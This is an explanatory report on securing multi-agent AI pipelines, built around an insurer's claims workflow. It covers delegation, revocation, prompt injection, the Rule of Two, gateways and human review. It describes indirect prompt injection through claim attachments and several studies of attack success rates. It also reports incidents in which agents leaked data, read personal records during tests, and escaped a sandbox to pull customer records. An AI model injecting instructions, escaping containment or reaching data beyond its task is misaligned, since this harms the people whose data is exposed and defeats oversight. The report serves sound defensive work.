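Scope attenuation means narrowing the scope each time authority passes to another agent. The rule is:

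A(k) ⊆ A(k−1) ∩ T(k)

Here A(k) is the authority of the agent at step k, A(k−1) is the authority of whoever delegated to it, and T(k) is what its task needs. ∩ means the overlap of two sets, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. So an agent may receive only permissions that its delegator has and its task needs.

In the insurance example, the handler is step 0. To show how the rule works at later steps, suppose the records checker spawns a date converter because old claims use different date formats, and the checker mistakenly lists email as something the task needs.

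| Step | Who | What the task needs, T(k) | Authority, A(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims handler | Not applicable | All files in the region; send letters; record decisions; approve payments |
| 1 | Orchestrator | For this policy: status, past claims, medical report and contact details; send one letter; record the decision; request papers from the hospital's system | The same, without the hospital's system |
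| 2 | Records checker | This policy's status; the treatment, date and payment for the patient's past claims | The same |
| 3 | Date converter | Dates of those past claims; send email | Dates of those past claims |

The orchestrator cannot request papers from the hospital's system because the handler has no access to it. The date converter cannot send email because the records checker can't. The orchestrator also does not get the handler's permission to approve payments, because the task does not need it. Limiting step 2 to the patient's own claims excludes those of a spouse or child on the same policy.

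Awkwardly, the orchestrator must therefore hold permission to read past claims, which it never reads itself, in order to pass that permission to the records checker. Jones and colleagues give an example that suggests a way round this, in which the token offered for exchange is valid only at the authorization server. If the insurer issues the orchestrator's token in the same way, the database will reject it, and the orchestrator can use it only to obtain narrower tokens. The authorization server then needs a rule about which agents may receive which permissions. Otherwise, the orchestrator could obtain a database token for itself.

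*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to five properties of a permission: its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the operations it allows, where the data may go, and how many further delegations it allows. A sub-agent's permission may not exceed its parent's in any of these, and the number of further delegations must decrease with each delegation. In one example, an orchestrator that summarises contracts may send results to the user or to internal systems. When it tries to give a formatting agent an external web address as a destination, the system rejects the delegation before that agent receives any work.

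The system must also check the scope of the agent taking the action. *xChk* (2026) gives a formula under which an action complies if any agent in the chain has permission for it. Since scopes can only shrink along the chain, this is equivalent to checking only the top agent's scope, so the date converter could read whatever the orchestrator may read. The production system the paper describes avoids this by checking each agent's own registered permissions.

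An authorization server can narrow permissions centrally, which makes them easier to withdraw but delays every delegation. South also describes token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, that let the holder make a narrower copy without contacting the issuer. These formats suit fast-moving groups of agents, but permissions are harder to withdraw because nobody has a full list of the copies.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the agreement on narrowing as "a shared design intuition" among a few early sources, not a settled consensus. The rule is hard to dispute, but determining T(k) is difficult.

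### Who decides what a task needs

The formula treats T(k) as known, but someone or something has to determine it. The rule catches a mistake in T(k) only when the parent lacks the permission that was wrongly included. It stopped the date converter from sending email, but if somebody mistakenly adds the medical report to the records checker's needs, the overlap will include the report, because the orchestrator is allowed to read it.

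For the planned sub-agents, an employee can write T(k) to match the list of fields each one receives. For an unplanned one, such as the translator, a model may have to propose the scope. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose a token's scope by comparing the task's meaning with the available permissions. Cryptography can then stop later agents from widening the scope, but it cannot show that the model chose well. Letting the orchestrator decide alone would repeat the problem of the pasted claim.

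The access a task needs also depends on how the agent does it. To find out whether the insurer has already paid for this operation, the records checker could search for one treatment and one date, or it could read ten years of claims and look for a match. Both methods work, but the second needs far more access. If the insurer sets T(k) after the model has made its plan, an intrusive plan will justify broad access. It would be better to offer a search tool that returns only "paid" or "not paid", so that the model can't choose a broader method.

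An agent can stay within its scope and still use data for the wrong purpose. Suppose the records checker, which is allowed to read past claims to find a duplicate payment, notices a claim for therapy and reports it to the policy reader as evidence of an earlier illness. It has read only permitted records, and the database shows no sign of misuse. A purpose label in the token, as in *DelegateGuard*, records what the insurer allowed, but an agent that has the data in its context can still use it for something else. Returning less data to the agent is more reliable than labelling the purpose. Actions that are each permitted can also do harm in combination, which scope attenuation does not address.

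### Registering agents and limiting their number

A token can name the records checker only if the records checker has an identity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends giving every running agent its own identifier, linked to a named owner. If forty records checkers running at once shared one identifier, it would not show which of them read a particular file. The framework also recommends managing agents in the same system as employees' accounts.

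The framework sorts deployments by how far the agents share common rules. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow an agreed set of rules. In open environments, the agents have no common authority. For each setting, the framework identifies which conditions make which failures more likely and links these to possible controls. It draws the controls from existing research and practice but does not test them.

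The insurer alone governs its pipeline, even if an outside company supplies the model. But if the hospital uses its own agent to answer the letter writer's emails, the insurer cannot stop that agent or withdraw its permissions. The controls that work inside the pipeline then no longer cover every agent involved.

An inventory of agents should list each agent's owner, purpose, parent, permissions, expiry time, model and model version. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SPIFFE, a common standard for identifying running software, certifies which machine or software container is running, but not which model. A supplier could therefore replace the model behind the records checker without changing its SPIFFE identity.

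People cannot fill in a form for every sub-agent that runs for only five minutes. The insurer could approve each type of agent once and let ordinary code register individual agents as the orchestrator spawns them. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses rules of this kind, which list the types of agent that may delegate to each other and set a maximum depth. A depth limit alone is not enough, because if every agent may start three others and the limit is three levels, one orchestrator can still lead to 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sub-agents. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend also limiting how many sub-agents run at once, how often they make requests and how many resources they use.

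These ceilings must apply to the whole run, because separate limits add up. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that the Agent Identity Protocol, a proposed token format, includes a spending limit that can shrink with each delegation, but applies it to each token separately. An orchestrator with a limit of $10 could give ten sub-agents a limit of $10 each, and together they could spend $100 without any of them exceeding its parent's limit. A limit on how many customer files an agent may open would have the same problem. To enforce either limit across the whole run, something outside the tokens has to keep a running total.

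### Checking authority again at each action

Under Reid and colleagues' recommendation, the insurer would check the handler's authority at every privileged action, particularly after a hand-off, a delay or a retry, rather than only at the start of the run. One reason is the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which a program that lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act on its behalf.

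Suppose the policy reader, which cannot send email, tells the letter writer to send the patient's medication list to the hospital and ask when the treatment began. The letter writer can send email, and it treats the request as legitimate because it came from inside the pipeline. Scope attenuation, which limits a child agent to permissions its parent holds, does not prevent this because the letter writer got its email permission from the orchestrator, not the policy reader.

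The insurer can close this gap by treating the request as a delegation. To act on it, the letter writer's software would have to exchange the policy reader's token for a new one. The policy reader's token does not include permission to use email, so the new token would not either, and the email tool would reject it. This works only if the software tracks whose request the letter writer is carrying out, which is difficult when instructions arrive as free text.

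Delays are another reason to check authority again. A letter may wait in a queue overnight, and by morning the policyholder may have withdrawn the claim or changed address. Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed operations can outlast their approvals. The email tool should therefore check the authority when it sends the letter, not only when the letter writer prepares it.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose making such checks without relying on permissions that stay fixed after a server issues a token. Their system stores relationships, such as "this handler delegated to this orchestrator", in a graph. When the records checker requests a file, the system looks for a valid chain of relationships and checks any conditions attached to them, such as an expiry time or a requirement to be inside the company network. These rules add to the insurer's existing ones, so an agent acting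 for a handler cannot open a file that the handler may not open. The insurer doesn't have to rewrite its existing rules, but the graph must be accurate and available whenever an agent acts.

Software performs these checks, so a person doesn't have to approve every search. However, the checks add delay and another system that can fail. A short-lived token may be enough for low-risk searches within a five-minute run, but letters, payments and access to medical reports justify a fresh check each time.

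### Withdrawing permission from part of a pipeline

If the insurer finds that the orchestrator is misbehaving and cancels its token, the records checker's token may still work. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old and new tokens, and the standard does not generally provide for passing a cancellation from one to the other. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of agents.

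It is also unclear which agents should lose their permissions. Suppose the claims orchestrator and a fraud team's pipeline use the same records checker, and the insurer withdraws only the orchestrator's delegation. If the system cancels all permissions held by the records checker and its sub-agents, the fraud team's work stops too. But if it cancels permissions only for agents within the insurer's own systems, an outside company's agent that received work from the records checker may keep its access.

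Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as arrows in a graph. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of arrows connects it to a trusted starting point. When the insurer removes arrow e from graph G, the agents that should lose authority are:

reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

Removing an arrow takes authority away from the agents that a chain reached before the removal but no chain reaches afterwards. The records checker keeps its authority because the fraud team's chain still reaches it. An outside agent, whichever company operates it, loses its authority if every chain to it ran through the removed arrow.

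Withdrawing several delegations at once can leave agents with authority they should have lost if the system considers each removal separately. For example, if the insurer removes both the claims and the fraud delegations, the records checker should lose its authority. But the system will find a surviving chain both times and leave that authority in place. In tests on random graphs, checking removals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

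Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents. In 13 of the 25, some agent had more than one parent, so shared agents do occur in practice. The tests included 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent still had another valid parent. VERA preserved the agent in all 320, while cancelling the whole branch always removed it. These results mostly follow by definition, because the researchers measured how well each method matched VERA's own rule. They show that the software implements the rule correctly, but not that the rule is right for every organisation.

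The rule may well be too permissive for personal data. After the insurer withdraws the claims delegation, the records checker should stop reading files for the knee claim, but it may continue working for the fraud team. An agent that stays "authorised" could mix the two purposes. Liu and colleagues say that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule. The insurer could avoid much of the problem by starting a separate records checker for each run, so that pipelines don't share one.

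VERA also leaves open how quickly news of a withdrawal reaches every system. It suggests estimating the exposure by multiplying an agent's rate of operations by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delivery delay. If the records checker makes two searches a second, its token lasts 300 seconds and news of the withdrawal takes 10 seconds to arrive, it could make up to 2 × (300 + 10) = 620 searches after the insurer withdraws permission. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this number. South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. With a limit of five searches, a delay in revocation would matter much less.

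### Sub-agents that keep running after their parent stops

Sub-agents can keep running after their orchestrator crashes or an employee stops it. Reid and colleagues list this as a distinct failure, in which sub-agents continue "invisibly and ungoverned". In the insurer's case, a supervisor might notice a wrong decision and stop the orchestrator, but the letter-writing sub-agent could still send the letter.

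One remedy is recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that shuts down first signals its sub-agents to stop, and they do the same for theirs. This fails if the orchestrator crashes before sending the signal, so each sub-agent also needs a time limit that the surrounding software enforces. The ceilings on number and resources reduce the damage from any sub-agents that keep running. *xChk* reports that its production system revokes an agent's descendants and their keys when somebody deletes the parent.

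Shutdown has to both revoke the agent's token and stop the agent. If the insurer only revokes the token, the records checker can't make new searches, but it still has the earlier results in its context and can keep sending them to its model or to other agents. If the insurer only stops the agent, any software with a copy of the token can still use it. Shutdown should also cancel queued actions, such as a letter waiting to go out, because they may no longer depend on a running agent.

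When a sub-agent stops running, the insurer should remove its registration and its entries in permission lists. South calls this de-provisioning and warns that an identity that survives revocation can remain a dormant threat. For a sub-agent that lasts five minutes, expiry can trigger the removal automatically. The insurer should still keep a record that the agent existed, or it won't be able to trace the identifiers in its logs to an agent.

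### How far the main proposals have come

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built SAGA, a system in which a central registry controls which agents may contact each other. Each user sets a policy for their agent that specifies which other agents may contact it and how many one-time keys each of them gets. Each key produces a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. With ten keys and fifty requests per token, another agent could make at most 500 requests before the user has to allow more.

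This gives the user firm control over contact, but it fits spawning poorly. SAGA assumes that only verified humans register agents, and its security depends on agents not registering others without human oversight. An orchestrator that spawns a translator overnight registers an agent without that oversight. Syros and colleagues treat an unregistered child that uses its parent's keys as a threat, but new sub-agents are a normal part of the work in the insurer's pipeline.

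| Proposal | What it enforces | What it assumes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| South (OpenID Foundation) | Nothing directly; recommends delegated tokens, narrowing and de-provisioning | Works best today within one organisation's login system | A white paper that builds on existing standards |
| Ibrahim and Li (relational authorisation) | A check of identity, delegation and scope at each request | An accurate graph of relationships, available at all times | Proofs and speed tests on synthetic models |
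| Syros and colleagues (SAGA) | Who may contact an agent, how often and for how long | Verified humans register every agent; the registry follows the rules | A working system, tested on scheduling, expense reports and joint writing |
| Liu and colleagues (VERA) | Which agents lose authority after a withdrawal | One surviving chain is enough; news of withdrawals arrives | A prototype, tested on controlled workflows but not at production scale |

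The proposals cover different parts of the problem, so the insurer would have to combine several. None of them determines which permissions a task needs. Zhou and Zhang argue that future tests should measure which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agents did. A records checker that opened only one file would pass a test of its behaviour even if it could have opened every file in the region, but a test of its permissions would fail it.

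### Standards work in late 2026

The 2020 standard for token exchange is still the main published basis for delegated tokens. Most newer work on chains of agents consists of drafts that individuals have submitted to the IETF. The IETF treats these drafts as work in progress, and they lapse after at most six months unless renewed.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use the "act" field in several kinds of token, so that systems from different suppliers can read it the same way. The April draft was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

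*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026 draft, expires 17 December 2026) gives each workflow a permanent identifier and sets rules for adding an actor to the chain at each exchange. In the simpler version, the receiving system trusts the authorization server to report the chain accurately. In the stronger version, each actor also signs its own step, so an auditor can later verify that the actor took part.

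The draft would also let a database base its decisions on earlier actors if the insurer chooses a version that discloses them. The insurer could then block requests that came through the faulty orchestrator. But the list of actors can reveal how a company handles a case. If the chain includes a fraud investigator's agent, for example, an outside translation service could learn that the insurer suspects fraud. Prasad and colleagues therefore also allow tokens that show only part of the chain or only the current actor.

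The draft does not define how to merge branches, so when three sub-agents report back to one orchestrator, an auditor has to reconstruct the connections from separate tokens. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* reports that another draft, Transaction Tokens for Agents, carries information about the user and the agents through a chain of calls but does not define a shared running budget. An insurer that builds its pipeline now can use the 2020 standard for the tokens, but it must write its own rules for narrowing scopes, counting sub-agents and passing on revocations, and may have to change them when the drafts are final.

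## How permitted tool calls combine into harmful outcomes

Narrow permissions do not prevent every harmful disclosure, because the insurer's pipeline has to read medical reports and send email to do its job. Suppose the patient's employer arranged the health policy, and the contact record lists the employer's personnel office. The orchestrator reads the hospital's report and passes it to the letter writer with the decision. The letter writer looks up the contact address and emails both documents there. The claims database and the mail system each receive a valid token, but the employer learns that the patient takes an antidepressant.

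As Zhou and Zhang explain, permission to open a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that credentials may let an agent into a system without determining what it may do there. A mail system that receives only a message and a valid token cannot determine whether the agent was permitted to send the document's contents. It would also need information about where the message's text came from, or at least what the agents had read earlier in the run.

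### Two incidents from 2026

Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that AI coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 technology companies in public code repositories. The images exposed customer records and unreleased product features. Taking a screenshot and saving a file to a repository are both ordinary steps for a coding agent, but together they cause harm when the screen shows real customer data and anyone can read the repository.

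Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) relays an October disclosure by India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, that agents from several AI developers had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during tests and read personal data. The agents used credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, for instance in public code repositories. A system that checks only whether a credential is valid would let such an agent in, even though its task gives it no reason to be there. The organisations had not detected the access. CERT-In did not name the organisations or the developers, so outsiders cannot judge how much data the agents read.

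An agent can arrive at a harmful sequence by mistake, or because someone has planted an instruction in the material it reads.

### How errors add up over a run

If each step in a run is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that all n steps are correct is pⁿ. With 99% reliability and 50 steps, this gives:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

About 40% of fifty-step runs contain at least one error. Fifty steps is not many, since four agents making a dozen tool calls each take 48. For 95% of these runs to be free of error, the insurer would need about 99.9% reliability per step.

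In practice, errors are not independent, since one wrong policy number can lead every later agent to a wrong result even if each does its own step correctly. Reid and colleagues note that early errors compound over every later step in long plans, which have no definite standard for checking whether they are good.

How much this changes the 60% depends on what the 99% measures. If the 99% is the reliability of a step whose inputs are all correct, the 60% still holds, because every step in an error-free run has correct inputs. The dependence between steps then only makes the other 40% of runs worse, because one error leads to several more.

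If the 99% is instead an average over all steps in real runs, anywhere from 50% to 99% of 50-step runs could be free of errors. The share is 50% if no run has more than one error, because a 50-step run contains half an error on average. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, which are then wrong at every step. Those runs are hard to spot because, for example, three agents that start from the same wrong date will agree with each other, and a reviewer may take their agreement as confirmation.

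A shared false premise also weakens checks. Suppose a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of errors, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.2%. About 90% of 50-step runs would then be free of error (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90). But if half of the errors come from a false premise that the check shares, it catches only 40% of all errors, and about 74% of runs are free of error (0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.74). Code that compares the name on the claim with the name in the customer record is therefore more useful than a second model that rereads the first one's message.

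Many errors are harmless, such as an unnecessary search. If one error in twenty is serious, and assuming errors are independent, about 2.5% of 50-step runs contain a serious error, or about 250 in 10,000 claims. All these rates are illustrative, and the insurer would have to measure its own.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. This can happen because a model receives its instructions and that material as text in the same context, with no reliable barrier between them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models. The AEPD distinguishes direct injection, in which someone types the text into the agent's prompt, from indirect injection, in which the text sits in a document, email or web page. Indirect injection is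 the greater worry for an insurer because anyone can submit a claim with attachments, which the pipeline reads without an employee opening them.

Planted text can also look more trustworthy after passing through a pipeline. The AEPD describes attacks in which the text enters early, goes through several transformations and mixes with legitimate data, until later stages treat it as reliable. For example, an attachment might contain a request for the insurer to send the complete file to an outside address. If the orchestrator summarises this as "the hospital requests the full file", the letter-writing agent receives what looks like an ordinary instruction from its orchestrator, with no sign that a stranger wrote it.

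Attack success rates vary widely between tests. *Bounded Agents* cites one with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which every model complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. In another test, on six leading models, the rates ran from 13% to 43%. Even the lowest rate offers limited protection, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 63%.

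A malicious request can also look legitimate. In *CONVERSE*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2026) had a customer's AI assistant deal with a service provider's agent in travel, real estate and insurance. The provider's agent made 864 improper requests, each with a plausible reason. In one, it asked for specifics about a homebuyer's guests, supposedly to find the best guest room, when "needs guest accommodation for family visits" would have been enough. Depending on the model, 37% to 88% of attempts to extract private information succeeded, as did 2% to 60% of attempts to cause an unwanted action, such as cancelling a medical appointment. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, but the more capable ones leaked more, so newer models may not do better. The insurer's letter writer would face the same difficulty if the hospital's agent asked for a full medication history "to complete the invoice".

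An email with a medical report attached does the same damage whether the agent sent it by mistake or because of a planted instruction. Controls on the sequence of tool calls can therefore address both causes, whereas a filter for malicious text does not prevent mistakes.

### The Rule of 2

The Rule of 2 started as a security rule for web browsers in 2021, and several writers have since adapted it to agents. In Meta's version, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within one session:

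- It can process untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously and requires a person's approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

The AEPD recommends the rule as a minimum and states what each pair of properties requires. If an agent reads uncontrolled input and can reach sensitive data, it must not act without human supervision. If it can reach sensitive data and act automatically, the organisation must guarantee the integrity of the information it reads. If it reads uncontrolled input and acts automatically, it must have no access to sensitive or personal data.

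The insurer's original orchestrator breaks the rule on its own, because it reads incoming claims, sees medical reports and records decisions. Suppose the insurer has a separate intake agent read the claims instead and report its findings to the orchestrator.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive data | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Yes: claims and attachments | Yes: medical reports | No |
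| Orchestrator | No: only other agents' findings | Yes: the findings | Yes: records the decision |
| Records checker | Yes: text that claimants wrote in past claims | Yes: customer records | No |
| Policy reader | No: the insurer's own policy documents | Yes: the treatment and its date | No |
| Letter writer | No: only the decision and the reason | Yes: name, address and decision | Yes: sends email |
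| Whole pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each agent now has at most two of the three properties, but the pipeline as a whole has all three. The orchestrator and the letter writer comply only if the insurer treats messages from other agents as trusted. If the intake agent copies an instruction planted in an attachment into its findings, the orchestrator can pass it to the letter writer, which can send email.

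Meta's wording, taken literally, permits this design because the limit applies within a session and a sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context. But Meta says the limit is meant to stop an attack from getting all the way from untrusted input, through private data, to an action, and free-text messages between agents leave that route open. The insurer should therefore apply the rule to the whole run and treat a message as untrusted if any of the material used to produce it was untrusted.

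Processing claims requires all three properties, so the insurer has to block the route somewhere. It could let the intake agent return only dates, amounts and treatment codes from a fixed list. These values can be wrong, but they can't contain an instruction. The records checker needs the same restriction because it reads text that claimants wrote earlier. The insurer could also let the letter writer send only standard letters to the address in the customer record, and hold anything else for a person to review. Meta suggests similar limits for an email assistant, which could send emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

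The AEPD also counts internal actions, such as changing an agent's long-term memory or copying sensitive information to another store inside the organisation. An intake agent that can write to a shared notes file would therefore have all three properties by itself.

The rule does little to prevent mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. It allows a letter-writing agent that reads only trustworthy input, and that agent could still send the email to the employer. The AEPD adds that data protection requires complete, up-to-date information and data minimisation, and limiting an agent to two of the properties ensures neither.

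### Session histories and budgets

The system in *Bounded Agents* routes each tool call through a gateway outside the model. The gateway records which types of action the run has already used and refuses any call that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, once any agent in the run has read a confidential document, no agent in that run may send an external message. Longer rules cover indirect routes, such as reading a document, writing its contents to another file and then sending that file to a colleague. Because the gateway is ordinary software, text that manipulates the model does not affect the gateway. An instruction such as "always ask before sending" lacks this protection because the model may not follow it.

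Sub-agents inherit the history, so handing the email to another agent does not reset that history. The gateway also keeps session budgets for irreversible actions and computing costs. If the budget allows two payments, the gateway refuses a third, even if the agent's token permits payments in general.

The tests in *Bounded Agents* assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. In simulated office, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. Without the gateway, 75% to 100% of attempts to send out data or money succeeded, depending on the task, and none succeeded with it. The gateway also reduced the success rate of destructive actions, such as deleting files, from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded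 used the same type of action as the user's real task.

The zero is partly due to the design, because the forbidden list already contained the combinations that the thefts required. In a separate test with 544 attempted data thefts, the full list stopped all of them, but removing a single pair let 39.9% succeed. The same test included 510 attacks that did direct harm, and 60.4% of these got past the full list because they needed only one permitted action.

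The gateway also blocked useful work. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task across 949 combinations of a task and an attempted attack.

| Simulated setting | No gateway | Gateway | Gateway with simulated human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Workplace chat | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

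The average loss was 13.9 percentage points, or 8.6 with approvals. The checks almost always took less than a millisecond, so the drawbacks are refused work and the time people spend approving exceptions, which the simulation did not include.

The insurer would run into this problem immediately. For every claim, the pipeline must read a medical report and then send a letter, so banning that pair of actions would stop all letters. The system can exempt a pair that the declared task needs, but that would also allow the email to the employer. A better solution is to define narrower types of action. After reading a report, the pipeline could still send a standard letter to the address on record, but not an email with free text or attachments. The personnel office might still receive a letter meant for the patient, but not the report.

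Sub-agents can also make requests at the same time. If one asks to read a report while another asks to send an email, both requests could pass before the history contains either, so the gateway has to decide on them one at a time. The history also covers only one session, so an attacker could have one run save a document and a later run send it. Of 24 attack variants designed to defeat the system, only this one worked. However, the same researcher built the system and designed the attacks, and none of the tests took place in a working company.

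### Tracking where data came from

A history of action types shows that the pipeline read a report and sent a letter, but not whether the letter contains anything from the report. Information-flow tracking is meant to detect this. Software labels data at its source, for example as "medical, claim 8841", and copies the label to anything an agent derives from that data. When an agent makes a tool call, the software checks the labels on the call's contents against what the recipient may receive.

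Labels can also show whether a value comes from a trustworthy source. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system that checks the origin of sensitive values in a tool call. With such a check, the insurer could require the recipient's address in every email to come from the customer record. An address planted in a claim would fail the check, even if the letter writer's model had accepted it. But the personnel office's address would pass because it is in the record. To stop that email, the insurer needs a label on the report that excludes employers as recipients, and a record that identifies the address as an employer's.

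A language model mixes everything in its context, so software cannot reliably tell which document a phrase in the model's output came from. A cautious tracker therefore gives all the output the strictest label of anything in the model's context. If the letter writer has seen the medical report, even "we will pay for your operation" counts as medical text, and the tracker blocks every letter or needs an exception for each one. Tracking works much better if the letter writer never receives the report and ordinary code fills in the name and address. CaMeL, a system discussed in *Bounded Agents*, separates the flow of data from the control of the steps, so that text in a document has less influence on what the agent does next.

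*Bounded Agents* also compares its session history with a simplified flow tracker. None of the 544 data thefts or 200 attacks meant to disrupt work got past the history, but 1.7% of the thefts and 60% of the disruptive attacks got past the tracker. The 60% figure is not surprising, because deleting a record need not send sensitive data anywhere. The simulation left out part of the tracking system it imitated, so the real gap may be smaller.

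### Allow-lists and circuit breakers

An allow-list names the services that agents may use and blocks all others. The AEPD recommends a catalogue that records the version and reliability of each service, with a narrower list for each kind of processing. The policy reader, for example, needs no web access if the insurer keeps its own up-to-date collection of policy documents. An allow-list also stops calls to services that don't exist, which models sometimes invent.

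The list of what an agent may use has to cover destinations as well as tools. An agent approved to use email can otherwise write to any address, and a tool that only loads web pages can send data out by including it in the web address. Meta suggests restricting an agent to web addresses that trusted sources return, so that it cannot visit one it has composed itself.

Circuit breakers stop a run automatically when it shows a predefined anomaly. The AEPD's examples include endless loops, mass access to data and attempts to transfer large amounts of it. Unusual volume is often a useful signal. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that the software company WorkOS noticed a surge of queries to its customer records, traced it to an internal sales tool and removed public access to the tool. The first confirmed access was five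 days earlier. WorkOS learned that an AI agent had made the queries only when a security researcher came forward and said the agent had escaped from a test.

The insurer can base its limits on what a normal claim requires. For instance, a run should stop if it opens the files of more than one policy, since the knee claim concerns only one. Other limits have to apply across runs, because each run could send the one letter that is normal for a claim while together they send forty to the same address in a night. Limits on volume won't catch a single report sent to the wrong person, so the insurer also needs the controls on content and recipients.

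The AEPD pairs circuit breakers with hard limits on the number of steps. When each step is 99% reliable, a limit of 20 would raise the share of error-free runs from 60% to about 82%, if the task fits into 20 steps. If it doesn't, the run stops partway, perhaps after the orchestrator has recorded a decision but before the letter writer has told the policyholder. The insurer therefore needs someone to take over the claim who can see which steps the agents have completed.

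## Where people can still review decisions

The insurer has to pick the few steps where human review matters most, and give the reviewer enough time and information to notice a mistake. Having a person approve every tool call would take too much staff time. If the insurer handles 400 claims a day and the agents make 25 tool calls on each, that is 10,000 approvals a day, most of them for routine searches. At 20 seconds each, they would take about 56 hours, the work of seven full-time clerks.

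### Levels of autonomy

Having a person approve every call is one way to divide the work between people and agents. The table lists arrangements ranging from those where agents only propose actions to those where a person only observes.

| Level | What the agents do | What the person does | In the knee claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Suggest each action | Carries it out | The clerk reads a draft decision and enters it by hand |
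| Ask every time | Prepare each tool call and wait | Approves or refuses it | The clerk approves all 25 calls |
| Stop at checkpoints | Work alone between fixed points | Reviews the result at each point | The clerk reviews a refusal before the orchestrator records it |
| Act unless stopped | Announce an action and carry it out after a delay | Can cancel it | The letter waits in a queue for an hour |
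| Act alone | Carry out the whole run | Observes, live or afterwards | The clerk sees a daily list of decisions |

A checkpoint is a point in a run where the pipeline must wait for a person's approval. A queue with a delay is not a checkpoint, because letters go out even if no one has reviewed them.

One pipeline can use several levels of autonomy. The AEPD recommends adjustable autonomy, from agents acting alone in low-risk processing to mandatory and detailed human intervention where the risk is high. It expects the controller to document the choice and base it on evidence. The insurer might let the policy reader search policy documents on its own but require a clerk to approve every refusal.

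### Choosing the checkpoints

The AEPD suggests requiring approval for high-impact actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. High-impact actions include editing sensitive data and making final decisions in fields such as healthcare. Irreversible ones include permanent deletions, payments and sent messages. An agent behaves unusually if, for example, it opens a database outside its area of work. Users can also set their own limits, such as requiring their approval for purchases above a certain sum.

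For the insurer, these criteria could lead to four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Criterion | What the person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the orchestrator records a refusal or a reduced payment | High impact | The policy clause, the medical facts it applies to and the search for past claims |
| Before a payment | Irreversible | The amount, the recipient and any earlier payment |
| Before a letter with free text, an attachment or an address not in the customer record | Irreversible | The whole letter |
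| When a run opens a second policy's files or spawns an unplanned sub-agent | Unusual | Whether the task needs it |

The payment checkpoint already exists, because the orchestrator has no permission to approve payments and a claims handler has to approve them. Ordinary code should enforce the other checkpoints.

This takes much less time than approving every call. Suppose 60 of the 400 claims end in a refusal or a reduced payment and need ten minutes each. The other 340 each need a 30-second payment approval, and 20 non-standard letters and unusual events need six minutes each. Review then takes about 15 hours a day.

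The insurer can remove some checkpoints by making actions reversible. If the database keeps the old address whenever an agent changes one, a clerk can restore it. Nobody can take back a medical report once an agent has sent it to an employer, so that action needs a checkpoint or a ban.

### What people do with approval requests

A checkpoint helps only if the reviewer would refuse a bad action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

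In a controlled study that tested attention more directly, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 20 seconds per request, the insurer's clerks would reach their fiftieth request in about 17 minutes.

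Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because the study compared the testers with Anthropic's own automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. A claims clerk might be more careful, but would face far more requests in a day. The study tested people who approve one command after another, so it is evidence against that arrangement, but weaker evidence about a ten-minute review of one refusal.

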